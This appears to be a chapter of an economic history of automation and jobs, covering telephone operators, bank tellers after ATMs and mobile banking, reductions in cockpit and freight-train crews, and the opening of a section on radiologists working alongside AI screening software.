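AT&T had money, its own equipment factory and a strong reason to automate, but it took almost sixty years after Norfolk to finish. The Feigenbaum and Gross study attributes the delay to how many other activities depended on operators and how little automation saved in small towns.

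Connecting calls was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Operators timed calls for billing, helped callers who had the wrong number, and understood exchange names, which a dial with only numbers could not handle. Engineers solved this by printing letters on the dial, so callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange. The company also had to build equipment that linked dial exchanges to manual ones, issue new telephones and directories, teach the public to dial, and get regulators to approve new rates.

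Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how such links can block automation. Suppose an activity has two steps, one of them switching, and automating either step saves 10 cents, but mixing a manual step with an automatic one adds 15 cents. Automating switching alone then raises the cost by 5 cents, even if the machine is free. Automating both steps saves 20 cents, but the company has to pay for all the new equipment at once, so it will wait until the machines improve or the market grows enough to justify the expense.

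Market size explains much of the order in which cities switched to dial. If the cost of manual switching rises with the square of the number of subscribers, a city with ten times as many subscribers saves a hundred times as much. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7 percent of the rest. More than two-fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas. The last manual exchange in AT&T's network was on Santa Catalina Island, off California, with about 2,000 residents.

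Scale does not fully explain the timing, because small independent companies in rural areas were among the first to buy Strowger's equipment. They found it hard to staff a switchboard around the clock, much as a private house could not justify an elevator operator. The Depression and wartime limits on copper also slowed AT&T down. Regulation as a monopoly is a less likely cause, because regulators let AT&T raise rates to pay for new equipment. Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones, took just as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

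### The work that lasted longest

Dial equipment could connect a local call if the caller knew the number, but operators still had to set up and charge for long-distance calls that went through several exchanges, look up numbers, and help callers in emergencies. These tasks were harder than local switching, and companies gave them to older and more experienced women. Customers began dialling their own long-distance calls in 1951, when AT&T introduced the service in Englewood, New Jersey. Directory assistance lasted longer because callers often had incomplete names or uncertain spellings, but online search later removed much of the need for it.

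Operators also provide relay services, a newer task. A deaf caller types or signs a message, and an operator speaks it to the other person and passes back the reply. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires telephone companies to provide these services, so demand for them does not depend on whether they cover their costs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* still counted 46,420 telephone operators and 226,890 switchboard operators, who mainly handle calls for a single organisation. By 2025, according to the Bureau's *Fastest declining occupations*, telephone operators had fallen about 92 percent to 3,500 and switchboard operators about 84 percent to 35,400. The Bureau projects 2,500 and 26,200 for 2035.

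The telephone operators who remain give out numbers, arrange special billing and refunds, handle some emergency calls, and help children and people with physical disabilities make calls. Few of them work for telephone companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 4,600 operators in May 2023, of whom 550 worked in telecommunications, 1,080 in general hospitals, and 790 in doctors' offices.

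## Bank tellers

Bank tellers are a well-known example of workers who kept their jobs after machines took over much of the work. American banks installed about 400,000 automated teller machines (ATMs) between 1969 and 2010, yet they employed more tellers in 2010 than in 1980. Since 2010, the number of tellers has fallen by about 40%. ATMs were already widespread by then, so the decline needs another explanation.

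### What the ATM took over

A teller's work used to be mostly cashing cheques, taking deposits, paying out cash and telling customers their balances. ATMs could do much of this. The first ATM in the United States opened at a Chemical Bank branch on Long Island in 1969, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015).

Customers were slow to adopt ATMs. When Citibank invested $50 million in them in 1977, most customers at one Queens branch still preferred to wait in line for a teller (Oks, 2026, *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*). Their reluctance didn't last, because ATMs were faster and worked at night. An ATM transaction also cost the bank 27 cents, compared with $1.07 for a teller. The law didn't count ATMs as branches, so banks could install them in states where they weren't allowed to open a branch.

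Tellers still dealt with small businesses, unusual payments and customers with problems. They were also on hand to sell things.

### Why teller jobs held up

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives the standard explanation for why teller jobs persisted. Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to operate, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Bessen also argues that the remaining tasks became more valuable. Tellers who knew their customers could sell them profitable services, and banks began to treat tellers as part of a "relationship banking team".

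Between 1988 and 2004, the number of tellers per urban branch fell 35 percent and the number of urban branches rose 43 percent, so urban branches had about 7 percent fewer tellers overall (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93). Banks would have needed 54 percent more branches to keep all the jobs. In an interview quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, Bessen puts the starting figure at 21 tellers per branch, which makes the loss about 11 percent. He also says that the technology "actually created more jobs", which his branch figures don't support.

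The national number of tellers did rise, from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015). The extra jobs must have come from places or years outside Bessen's comparison. Autor adds that tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. Total US employment grew by about 40 percent over those thirty years, so keeping the same share would have required about 700,000 tellers in 2010.

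Deregulation also gave banks reasons to open branches, independent of ATMs. Over the same decades, states lifted long-standing restrictions on where banks could open them. Narayanan, Ratnadiwakara and Strahan (2025), in *The Decline of Bank Branching*, call deregulation the main driver of the restructuring in that period, when large banks bought smaller ones and expanded into new markets. Bessen and Autor also mention deregulation, but as an addition to the effect of cheaper branches.

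The ATM's effect on teller jobs depends on how many branches and tellers banks would have had without it. Suppose deregulation alone would have produced 20 percent more urban branches, each still with 20 tellers. Teller jobs would then have risen by 20 percent. They actually fell by 7 percent, so the ATM would have eliminated more than a fifth of the jobs that would otherwise have existed. The ATM would have eliminated no jobs only if the number of urban branches would have fallen by at least 7 percent without it. That seems unlikely during a wave of deregulation, although debit cards and the direct deposit of wages were also reducing the work at each branch. ATMs probably did reduce the number of teller jobs, and the opening of new branches offset most of the loss.

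Bank branches also only partly resemble weaving, where cheaper cloth led people to buy far more of it. Households wanted the extra cloth, but banks opened the extra branches largely to win customers from each other, and they could stop when a branch no longer helped them do that.

### The fall in employment

The table gives figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, including its *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007* and the current edition of its handbook entry *Tellers*. Pay is the median for a full-time year, not adjusted for inflation.

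| Year | Tellers | Median annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 607,960 | $22,920 |
| 2011 | 544,150 | $24,590 |
| 2022 | 352,440 | $36,380 |
| 2025 | 339,200 | $43,030 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 | |

The number of tellers in 2025 was 44 percent below the 2007 figure, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to fall by another 13 percent by 2035. The Bureau's earlier projections were much too high. *Tellers*, in its 2008–09 handbook, projected growth from 608,000 jobs in 2006 to 689,000 in 2016, partly because banks were opening branches in supermarkets and shopping malls. A few years later, the Bureau named online and mobile banking as a threat to tellers but still projected 567,300 of them for 2020.

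Politicians have cited bank tellers as evidence both that automation eliminates jobs and that it doesn't. President Obama said in 2011 that ATMs had replaced tellers, when the country still had more than half a million tellers. More recently, Vice President Vance told the New York Times that the country has more tellers today than when the ATM was created. Oks says it has far fewer, but the University of Michigan's *Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* puts the 1970 number at just under 300,000, so Vance may be literally right. Most of the growth since then came in the 1970s, though, when ATMs were still rare.

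### Oks's argument about mobile banking

David Oks, who writes a blog on economics and technology, accepts that ATMs didn't reduce teller employment, but argues in a March 2026 post that the iPhone did. The ATM took over some of the teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch, so it was worth having people there to serve them and sell to them. Customers stopped coming once they could use a banking app to check balances, move money and deposit cheques from anywhere. The tellers' remaining tasks then lost their value, even though no machine had taken them over.

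Oks says that the number of full-time tellers fell by about half between 2010 and 2022, from 332,000 to 164,000. With part-time tellers included, the Bureau's figures show a 37 percent drop from 560,000 over the same years. Oks also reports that Bank of America closed about 40 percent of its branches between 2008 and 2025. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, independently makes the same distinction and adds that the share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025.

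Aman Agarwal, a reader of the post, objected that teller jobs were still increasing in 2005, when 44 percent of American internet users already banked online, according to a Pew survey. Cheques are probably part of the explanation, because a customer with a home computer still had to take a paper cheque somewhere, while a customer with a phone could photograph it. The change also needed new laws. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* credits the Check 21 Act of 2003 with helping to make deposits by phone possible, and Schickling points to a 2000 law that gave electronic signatures the same force as ink.

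The best evidence for the argument is where banks have closed branches. Narayanan and his co-authors compared branches of the same bank in the same year by the age, income, education and stock ownership of nearby residents. Banks were more likely to close branches in areas with richer and better-educated residents, who adopt digital banking earlier and visit branches less often. Their summary, *How Technology Hits Our Local Bank Branches* (2025), reports that in recent years banks closed about 5 percent of branches a year where customers were most sensitive to interest rates and less than 2 percent where they were least sensitive.

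That comparison also points to a cause that Oks leaves out. A branch is profitable partly because local customers leave money there at low interest. Customers with an app can easily move their money to a bank that pays more, so the branch earns less from them even if they still visit. Other researchers cited by Narayanan and colleagues emphasize the very low interest rates after the 2008 financial crisis, which also made deposits less valuable to banks. The crisis and the smartphone arrived at nearly the same time, so we cannot separate their effects using national totals.

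### Fewer tellers in the branches that stayed open

Branch closures explain only part of the lost teller jobs. The United States had more than 90,000 branches at the peak around 2010, and the FDIC (2025), which insures bank deposits, counted more than 76,000 bank offices in June 2025, a fall of about 16 percent. Narayanan and colleagues put the loss at roughly 20,000 branches, or 22 percent. Teller jobs fell by 39 percent between 2010 and 2025, so the number of tellers per branch must have fallen by about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the teller count includes credit unions and the branch counts do not.

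The timing fits this too. By 2016 there were already 29 percent fewer full-time tellers than in 2010, while the number of branches had hardly changed. In *The Branch Puzzle* (2018), Federal Reserve economists Anenberg, Chang and colleagues found it surprising that branches had lasted so well when more than a third of bookshops had closed. In a 2016 survey, over 70 percent of households used online banking, but 84 percent of those with a bank account had visited their branch in the past year. People who banked online were only 2 percentage points less likely to have visited the branch where they had their checking account. But one visit a year was enough to be counted, and a branch that customers visit once a year needs far fewer tellers than one they visit every week.

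Bank branches have outlasted much of the teller's work and may even be recovering. *Branch openings outpace closings for three straight quarters* (Place, 2026) reports the first sustained rise in US branch numbers in 17 years. According to American Banker's *The more things change* (2026), bank executives want branches to attract depositors, and the head of the bank PNC called new retail clients the key to growing deposits. But branches inside shops, which the Bureau had once expected to provide teller jobs, are still disappearing. NCRC's *Bank branch trends for 2026 (2nd quarter)* (2026) counts 19 openings and 96 closures of such branches over five quarters.

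This is hard to reconcile with Oks's claim that mobile banking removed any real reason to have branches, but easier to reconcile with his explanation of what happened to tellers. The Bureau still projects a decline, partly because it expects video kiosks to let one teller serve several branches and improved ATMs to issue cards and detect counterfeit notes.

### What the remaining tellers do

Bessen and Autor expected tellers to move from handling cash to selling and advising. This partly happened, but much of the new work went to people with other job titles. The Bureau's current description of a teller still begins with routine transactions and counting the cash drawer. Tellers may recommend a loan or a savings product, but they refer interested customers to someone else.

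The person serving customers in a bank branch is now often a "universal banker" or "relationship banker", who handles transactions but also sells products and knows about lending. *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, Kiernan's report for the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job advertisements, finds that postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds since 2010 as these roles have spread. Some of the decline in tellers is therefore a change of job title. The new jobs paid nearly $70,000 a year when they appeared in the early 2010s but now pay around $52,000, which is still about a fifth more than a teller earns.

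Few tellers move up to the better jobs in banking. Kiernan reports that 64 percent get a promotion within three years, but many of them just become senior tellers, and only 4 percent of tellers go on to higher-paid occupations such as loan officer. Most of those occupations usually require a degree, which 83 percent of tellers don't have.

Tellers' median pay rose by 88 percent between 2007 and 2025, while consumer prices rose by about 55 percent, a real gain of roughly a fifth. Almost all of that gain came after 2011, while teller jobs were disappearing. As with the high-risk occupations in the Chicago Fed comparison, the median may have risen partly because less experienced workers were no longer being hired. Tellers still earn 16 percent less than the median American worker.

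### Automating tasks and replacing the arrangement

Oks concludes from this history that a machine that takes over tasks within an existing way of working, as the ATM did, leaves gaps that people have to fill, because the building, the procedures and the customers' habits all assume that people are there. A new way of working, such as mobile banking, can remove the need for the place where the job was done, and then it no longer matters whether a machine could have done the remaining tasks.

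Forecasts based on tasks can miss the second kind of change. An analyst in 2007 who listed a teller's tasks and asked which ones a machine could do at the counter would have rated selling and reassurance as safe, even though both depended on customers coming in to cash a cheque.

But Oks goes too far when he says only this second kind of change displaces workers. Dial telephones removed most young operators' jobs while leaving the telephone network in place, and automatic elevators replaced operators while running in the same shafts. Mobile banking is also only partly a case of replacing the arrangement. The app took over deposits and transfers, a large part of tellers' remaining work, and left customers to do some of it themselves, as elevator passengers and telephone callers had.

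It is also hard to predict when an arrangement will end. Anenberg and colleagues quote George Mitchell, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, who warned in 1975 that banks still opening branches were misreading the technology. The number of branches then more than doubled, and the decline he expected began 35 years later.

Oks and Schickling apply the lesson to AI and reach different conclusions. Oks expects little displacement while companies fit AI into jobs designed for people, and much more once they organise whole firms around it. He sees no clear reason why such firms would need people. Schickling thinks that AI is still in its "ATM phase" and that fears of widespread job loss are probably overblown, because employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has generally kept pace with employment in other occupations. The same would have been true of tellers in 2007, the year Apple released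 the iPhone.

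## Airline pilots and flight engineers

Unlike bank branches, which lost visitors, airlines kept gaining passengers while three of the five jobs in the cockpit disappeared. Around 1950, a large airliner crossing an ocean carried two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. By the 1990s, a new airliner needed only the two pilots. All five people worked in the same cockpit for the same airline, so demand for air travel cannot explain why only the pilots' jobs lasted.

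### From five people to two

Airline crews grew before they shrank. *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981) covers the American history. In 1931 US rules required a copilot only on aircraft that could carry 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds. Few airliners were that big, so most flew with one pilot. Two pilots became usual from 1933, the year Pan American began carrying a mechanic on some aircraft for repairs in flight and at remote airfields. In 1935 it made the flight engineer a regular member of its flying-boat crews. Ocean flights also needed a radio operator, because long-distance messages went in Morse code, and a navigator to work out the aircraft's position from the stars and radio signals.

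The dates in the table are approximate, because airlines and routes differed.

| Role | What took over | When it left most new airliners |
|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Voice radio that pilots could use themselves | 1940s and 1950s |
| Navigator | Doppler radar, then inertial navigation | 1960s and early 1970s |
| Flight engineer | Automatic control of fuel, electrical and other systems, with computer-driven warning displays | From 1965 on short routes, in the 1980s on long ones |

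Inertial navigation equipment measures an aircraft's accelerations to calculate how far it has moved from a known starting point. It needs no outside signals, so a pilot who typed in the route could do without a navigator. Voice radio took over less of the radio operator's job than inertial navigation did of the navigator's, because it removed the need for Morse code but pilots still had to do the talking.

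Like the bowling pinsetters, navigators are missing from Bessen's tally of vanished occupations, because the 1950 census counted them together with pilots.

### The dispute over the third seat

Flight engineers lasted longest of the three, partly because a regulation and then union contracts protected their jobs. In 1947, after a series of accidents, federal regulators held hearings on crew size. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, and the flight engineers argued that heavier traffic, complicated four-engine aircraft and constant radio work were tiring pilots. The airlines replied that domestic flights no longer needed the engineer's old duties, such as repairs at remote stations and monitoring fuel. The regulators sided with the unions and, from 1948, required a flight engineer on every transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds.

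The rule used weight as a stand-in for workload, so the first big American jets, the Boeing 707 and the DC-8, flew with three people regardless of what their equipment could do. The rule left open whether a pilot or a flight engineer would fill the third seat, and the two groups fought over it. In 1961 a federal mediation board decided for the pilots at one airline, which set off labour disputes at others. By the 1970s the dispute at several airlines was over whether to keep a third pilot.

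In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) dropped the weight rule and began to judge each new design by the crew's workload. It certified the DC-9 for two people that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. Members of the Air Line Pilots Association at United Airlines wanted three in the 737, and after a long trial, arbitrators gave them a third crew member for the length of the next contract. Three smaller airlines did the same. At Aloha, which flew in fair weather and light traffic, another arbitrator allowed two. When Wien, an Alaskan airline, cut its 737 crews to two in 1977, its pilots went on strike, and the dispute lasted until a presidential board ended it in 1979. By then, bargaining alone had kept a third crew member in the 737s at United and Western, over a decade after the FAA had approved the aircraft for two.

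### What the 1981 task force found

In August 1980 the FAA certified the DC-9-80, a larger version of the DC-9, for a two-person cockpit crew. ALPA objected, and The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reports that an agreement to appoint a task force averted a pilots' walkout on 2 March 1981. The task force members were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA; Fred Drinkwater of NASA; and Howard Leaf, an Air Force general. They had 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the coming generation of jets, including the Boeing 757 and 767.

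Boeing and ALPA both presented accident studies. Boeing's found two-person crews safer. ALPA objected that Boeing's three-person group included wide-body jets with higher accident rates, but its own two-person group included turboprops, which also had higher rates. McLucas and his colleagues instead started again from the raw records of US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980, which contained 230 accidents. Official investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

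| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Crews of two | Crews of three |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from people hurt by turbulence in Boeing 747s. Crews of two had a crew-related accident rate 16 percent lower than crews of three per departure, but 65 percent higher per hour. The ranking reverses because crews of three flew longer trips. McLucas and colleagues preferred the count by departures, since most accidents happen near airports, but neither count separates the effect of crew size from the effects of aircraft and route. Crews of two flew small twin-engine jets on short trips, and only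 the 737 flew with both sizes of crew.

They also reviewed the investigation files for the 74 accidents to see whether another crew member would have helped. The files recorded what had happened but not why, and none covered crew size.

Incident reports gave the unions more support. Crews of two probably reported straying from their assigned altitude more often than crews of three. In near-collisions that a three-person crew had noticed in time, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37 percent of cases. If all three had been equally good at spotting traffic, that figure would have been about 33 percent, so the third person was a useful lookout. But we don't know from this figure how often the pilots would have seen the other aircraft themselves a few seconds later. The task force did not rely on the reports because they were voluntary and unverified.

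It concluded that the safety records of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable, that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, and that safety did not justify a third. The accident record supports this less strongly than it seems to. Two-person crews had made 19 million departures. At one fatal accident per million departures, about the highest rate of the period, they would have had 19 fatal accidents, and chance could easily move that number by eight or nine either way. A doubling of the risk would have been detectable in these data, but a 25% increase would not. The case for two-person crews rested more on the workload tests, in which the manufacturer compared the timing of every task in the new cockpit with that in an earlier DC-9.

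The 757 and 767 entered service with two pilots and no flight engineer, as did a redesigned 747 in 1989. Fatal accident rates kept falling as flight engineers left. Collision warnings, terrain warnings and better training arrived in the same years, so the decline does not prove that the engineers added nothing to safety, but the harm that the unions had predicted never became visible.

### Why the second pilot stayed

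Autopilots now fly most of a normal flight. The pilots program the route, watch the instruments, talk to controllers and decide what to do when plans change. Unions defend the second pilot's seat with much the same arguments they used, unsuccessfully, for the flight engineer's. But removing the flight engineer still left two pilots who could check each other or take over if one collapsed, and a single pilot would have no such backup.

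It is hard to measure how often crew intervention matters, because the problems crews fix leave little trace. A NASA-led study, summarised by the Flight Safety Foundation, tried to quantify what pilots contribute and reported that crews routinely handle equipment failures and changes of plan. Cleared to Dream's *Reduced Crew Operations*, a white paper that presents ALPA's case, refers to an estimated 50 million events that human intervention kept from becoming accidents. That estimate doesn't measure how many of those events one pilot, or a better machine, would have handled.

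The evidence on workload is more direct. ALPA's *Two Pilots on Every Flight Deck are Critical* describes an FAA and NASA simulator study in which pilots flying alone dropped tasks, used checklists less and made more errors, even after fairly minor problems. They flew a Boeing 737 cockpit, which is designed for two, so the study is good evidence against removing a pilot from today's aircraft but weaker evidence against flying alone in a cockpit designed for one.

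Law and contracts also protect the second pilot. US airline rules require at least two pilots in any aircraft, and the European Union requires two for commercial flights in any turbojet or any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Pilots' unions can strike over crew size, as Wien's did. Insurers have had little to decide so far, because no airline may carry passengers in a large jet with one pilot.

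### The European study of flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers have asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider two changes. The first, "extended minimum-crew operations", would let one pilot fly the cruise alone while the other slept. It is meant to reduce the number of extra pilots that long flights now carry so that pilots can take turns resting. The second, "single-pilot operations", would put only one pilot on board.

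EASA commissioned research from the Dutch and German aerospace centres, and *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the results for flights in which one pilot sleeps while the other flies. The researchers listed what a normal two-pilot crew does in each kind of situation, from a routine handover to an engine failure, and asked what would change if one pilot were asleep. They drew on published research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. An experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator tested fatigue, boredom and grogginess after waking, and one in an A350 simulator tested how pilots handled failures alone. In the procedure they tested, a pilot was away from the controls for 150 minutes, including time to wake up and be briefed.

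The hardest problem was detecting that the lone pilot was no longer fit to fly. In an earlier simulation, a colleague took about 90 seconds on average to notice. Eye trackers, heart monitors and similar sensors are not yet as reliable as a colleague, particularly when a pilot is only partly impaired. A colleague can notice sweating or odd decisions and ask a question. Software that looks for illogical inputs helps little in cruise, when a healthy pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. Since 2020 some small aircraft have carried a system that lands them automatically if the pilot collapses, but someone or something has to recognise the emergency first.

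A sleeping pilot is also a poor backup. Grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. The test procedure barred the woken pilot from making decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants found this hard to obey, especially when the woken pilot was the captain. In one test, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Toilet breaks were also a problem, because the lone pilot could not leave the seat and healthy pilots go, on average, only a little more than two hours between breaks.

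Some results were less alarming. The woken pilots felt groggy and found it hard to work as a crew again, but their performance did not measurably drop, and crews handled an engine fire as well as usual. But there were few participants, and in the fire test the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Manufacturers had also not given the researchers details of some systems meant to support a lone pilot. Rutten and colleagues concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is a weaker claim than saying that flying alone is unsafe.

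EASA accepted the study's conclusion. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that the agency wanted more research and new technology before recommending any change for large airliners. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, cites the study in a paper to the UN's aviation body, but goes further and doubts that the risks could ever be managed.

In 2026 the second pilot was still mandatory, though automation kept advancing. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation after demonstrations that included cockpit systems.

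### Small jets with one pilot

Owners and private pilots already fly some small jets alone, but their record may not provide the missing evidence. For forty years the FAA also let trained pilots fly certain older Cessna Citations alone, although the jets were certified for two. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) ended the practice in September. Inspectors had found incomplete and falsified training records, and 13 of the 14 holders of one type of exemption had lost it or failed to get it renewed. The FAA also reported that, among Citations flown by one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of newer or lighter models.

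The accident comparison can't show whether a second pilot makes flights safer, because both groups had one pilot. The FAA also calculated the rates per aircraft, not per flight, so a jet that flew twice as often would look twice as dangerous. Industry groups asked for the underlying data (Ryan, 2026, *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*). By October the FAA's administrator supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

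### Would passengers fly without pilots?

In 2017 the bank UBS asked about 8,000 people whether they would take a flight with no pilot. Some 54 percent said they were unlikely to, and 17 percent said they were likely to. Half said they would not buy such a ticket even if it was cheaper.

Airlines could not cut fares much by removing pilots. UBS estimated that pilotless flight would save the industry more than $35 billion a year. Airlines carried about four billion passengers in 2017, so passing on the whole saving would have cut the average fare by about $9. Removing only one of the two pilots would save less.

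These answers concern a product that nobody has used. Some New York building owners kept elevator operators for a few years, until tenants trusted the buttons. Passengers kept flying when airlines removed the flight engineer. By 1980, aircraft with two-person crews made 42 percent of US scheduled passenger departures, though few passengers would have known how many people were in the cockpit. Passengers would be much more likely to notice a flight with no pilot. Removing only the second pilot falls somewhere in between, and I know of no good measure of how many passengers would pay to keep that pilot.

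### Driverless metros and two-person freight trains

Railways make it easier to separate the effects of technical difficulty from those of rules and bargaining, because a train in trouble can usually stop and an aircraft cannot. Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983, and Paris converted its busy Line 1 to driverless running in 2011 and 2012. Both carry large numbers of passengers on closed tracks under central control. London's Victoria line trains have driven themselves between stations since 1968 but still have an operator in the cab, a difference that driving technology cannot explain.

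American freight train crews shrank much as cockpit crews did. They went from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*, a 2026 ruling by the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The engineer drives the train, while the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with mechanical trouble, which on a long freight line may happen far from any other help.

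Some railways want to run trains with the engineer alone. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) took up the question after a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013, killing 47 people. The train had rolled away after its engineer parked it for the night, and Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident.

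The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a rule requiring two-person train crews in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019 because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, and in 2024 the FRA adopted a rule that requires two people by default. Small railways can keep some established one-person operations, but the largest must first convince the FRA that running with one person would be at least as safe as running with two.

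Railways sued, and in August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1. The railways had argued that the FRA ignored the labour cost of the second crew member. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the majority discounted this cost partly because the FRA might still approve one-person crews. NTU, a taxpayers' group whose foundation backed the railways in court, objects in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* that one-person crews have operated safely and that no substantial data justify the rule. The train drivers' union, BLET, credited the Trump administration with defending a rule that the Biden administration had written.

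### The safety case and the cost case

In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation joined the pilots' campaign to keep two people in the cockpit. The federation's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Sara Nelson, who leads the US flight attendants' union, calling the manufacturers' plans "cost-cutting dressed up as progress". Jason Ambrosi, ALPA's president, added that passengers won't accept the loss of a pilot, but gave no figures.

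Unions gain jobs from larger crews, so their safety claims deserve the same scrutiny as the manufacturers'. McLucas and colleagues thought it was a mistake to treat either side as insincere, and noticed that pilots tended to trust the crew size they were used to. Airlines have a financial interest in smaller crews, but also in safety, because losing an aircraft would cost them far more than they saved on a salary.

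Letting one pilot sleep would also save airlines less money than the campaign suggests. Rutten and colleagues expected airlines to pay for new automation, procedures and training, and found few savings unless regulators also let pilots work longer shifts. They saw no sign that regulators would. Large savings come only when a flight needs fewer pilots on board.

No airline has flown large jets with one pilot, so there are no accident statistics to show whether it is as safe as flying with two. If airlines started, the statistics would still be slow to show a difference. Suppose that airliners with two pilots have one fatal accident in every five million flights, which is close to the recent rate, and that flying with one pilot doubles that rate. Airlines would need to make roughly 40 million one-pilot flights to have a good chance of detecting the difference, about as many flights as all the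 world's airlines make in a year.

When the data are this thin, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In 1981 the manufacturer had to show that two people could manage the work, and an inconclusive accident record did not prevent the move to a smaller crew. EASA now requires proof that one pilot at the controls would be as safe as two, so an inconclusive record is enough to stop the change. The FRA shifted the burden of proof in the same way for railways between 2019 and 2024. The second pilot's job is therefore most secure while nobody can measure how much the second pilot adds. Better sensors and realistic trials of single-pilot cockpits could make that measurable without putting airline passengers on single-pilot flights.

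## Radiologists and translators

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, do work that is easier to check than a second pilot's, because a biopsy or operation often later shows whether they were right. Anyone who reads both languages can check a translation. Radiologists are now scarce and very well paid, while translators have lost work and income. Forecasters had expected AI to take over both occupations early, since each turns one kind of information into written text.

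### Hinton's prediction and what followed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped lead to today's AI, told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that neither of the two other leading AI researchers on stage objected.

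The ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent since the prediction, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and 1,470 of those had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. A careers site at Arizona State University gives a median of about $412,000 and projects that jobs will grow by 5 percent between 2025 and 2035. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so the number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists.

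Britain has a similar shortage. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* found that demand for complex imaging grew by 9 percent in a year while the workforce grew by 4.3 percent. It estimates that the country has 32 percent fewer consultant radiologists than it needs, a gap of more than 2,300 full-time doctors. *UK radiology workforce gap widens* reports that the shortfall will reach 40 percent by 2030 if nothing changes. The shortfall is a professional body's estimate of need, which doesn't always turn into jobs, and the number of departments with a hiring freeze doubled in the same year. Hospitals spent £362 million on outsourcing and temporary cover, more than enough to pay for the missing consultants.

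Hinton has since conceded that the 2016 remark was too broad and said he meant only image analysis. On that subject he was at least partly right, because software now outperforms specialists on some kinds of scan. His advice to stop training radiologists was much worse. A radiologist's residency takes five or six years, so the doctors it would have turned away in 2016 qualified around 2022, during the shortage.

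### What the software does and what the doctor does

Breast screening is a clear example of the division of work. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read every mammogram. The Berlin company Vara sells software for breast screening, and Grand Challenge's *Vara*, an entry in a register of medical AI products, describes how the software works before, during and after the reading.

Before anyone looks at the images, the software compares them with the woman's earlier ones and scores the examination. The score can move suspicious cases up the queue and determine how many radiologists should read each examination. While the radiologist reads, the software outlines suspicious areas and drafts a report. If the radiologist then calls the mammogram normal or harmless but the software rates it as highly suspicious, the software prompts a second look.

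The radiologist has to decide whether each outlined area is a real finding, look for anything the software has missed, and take responsibility for the report. Radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, and some perform procedures such as opening blocked blood vessels.

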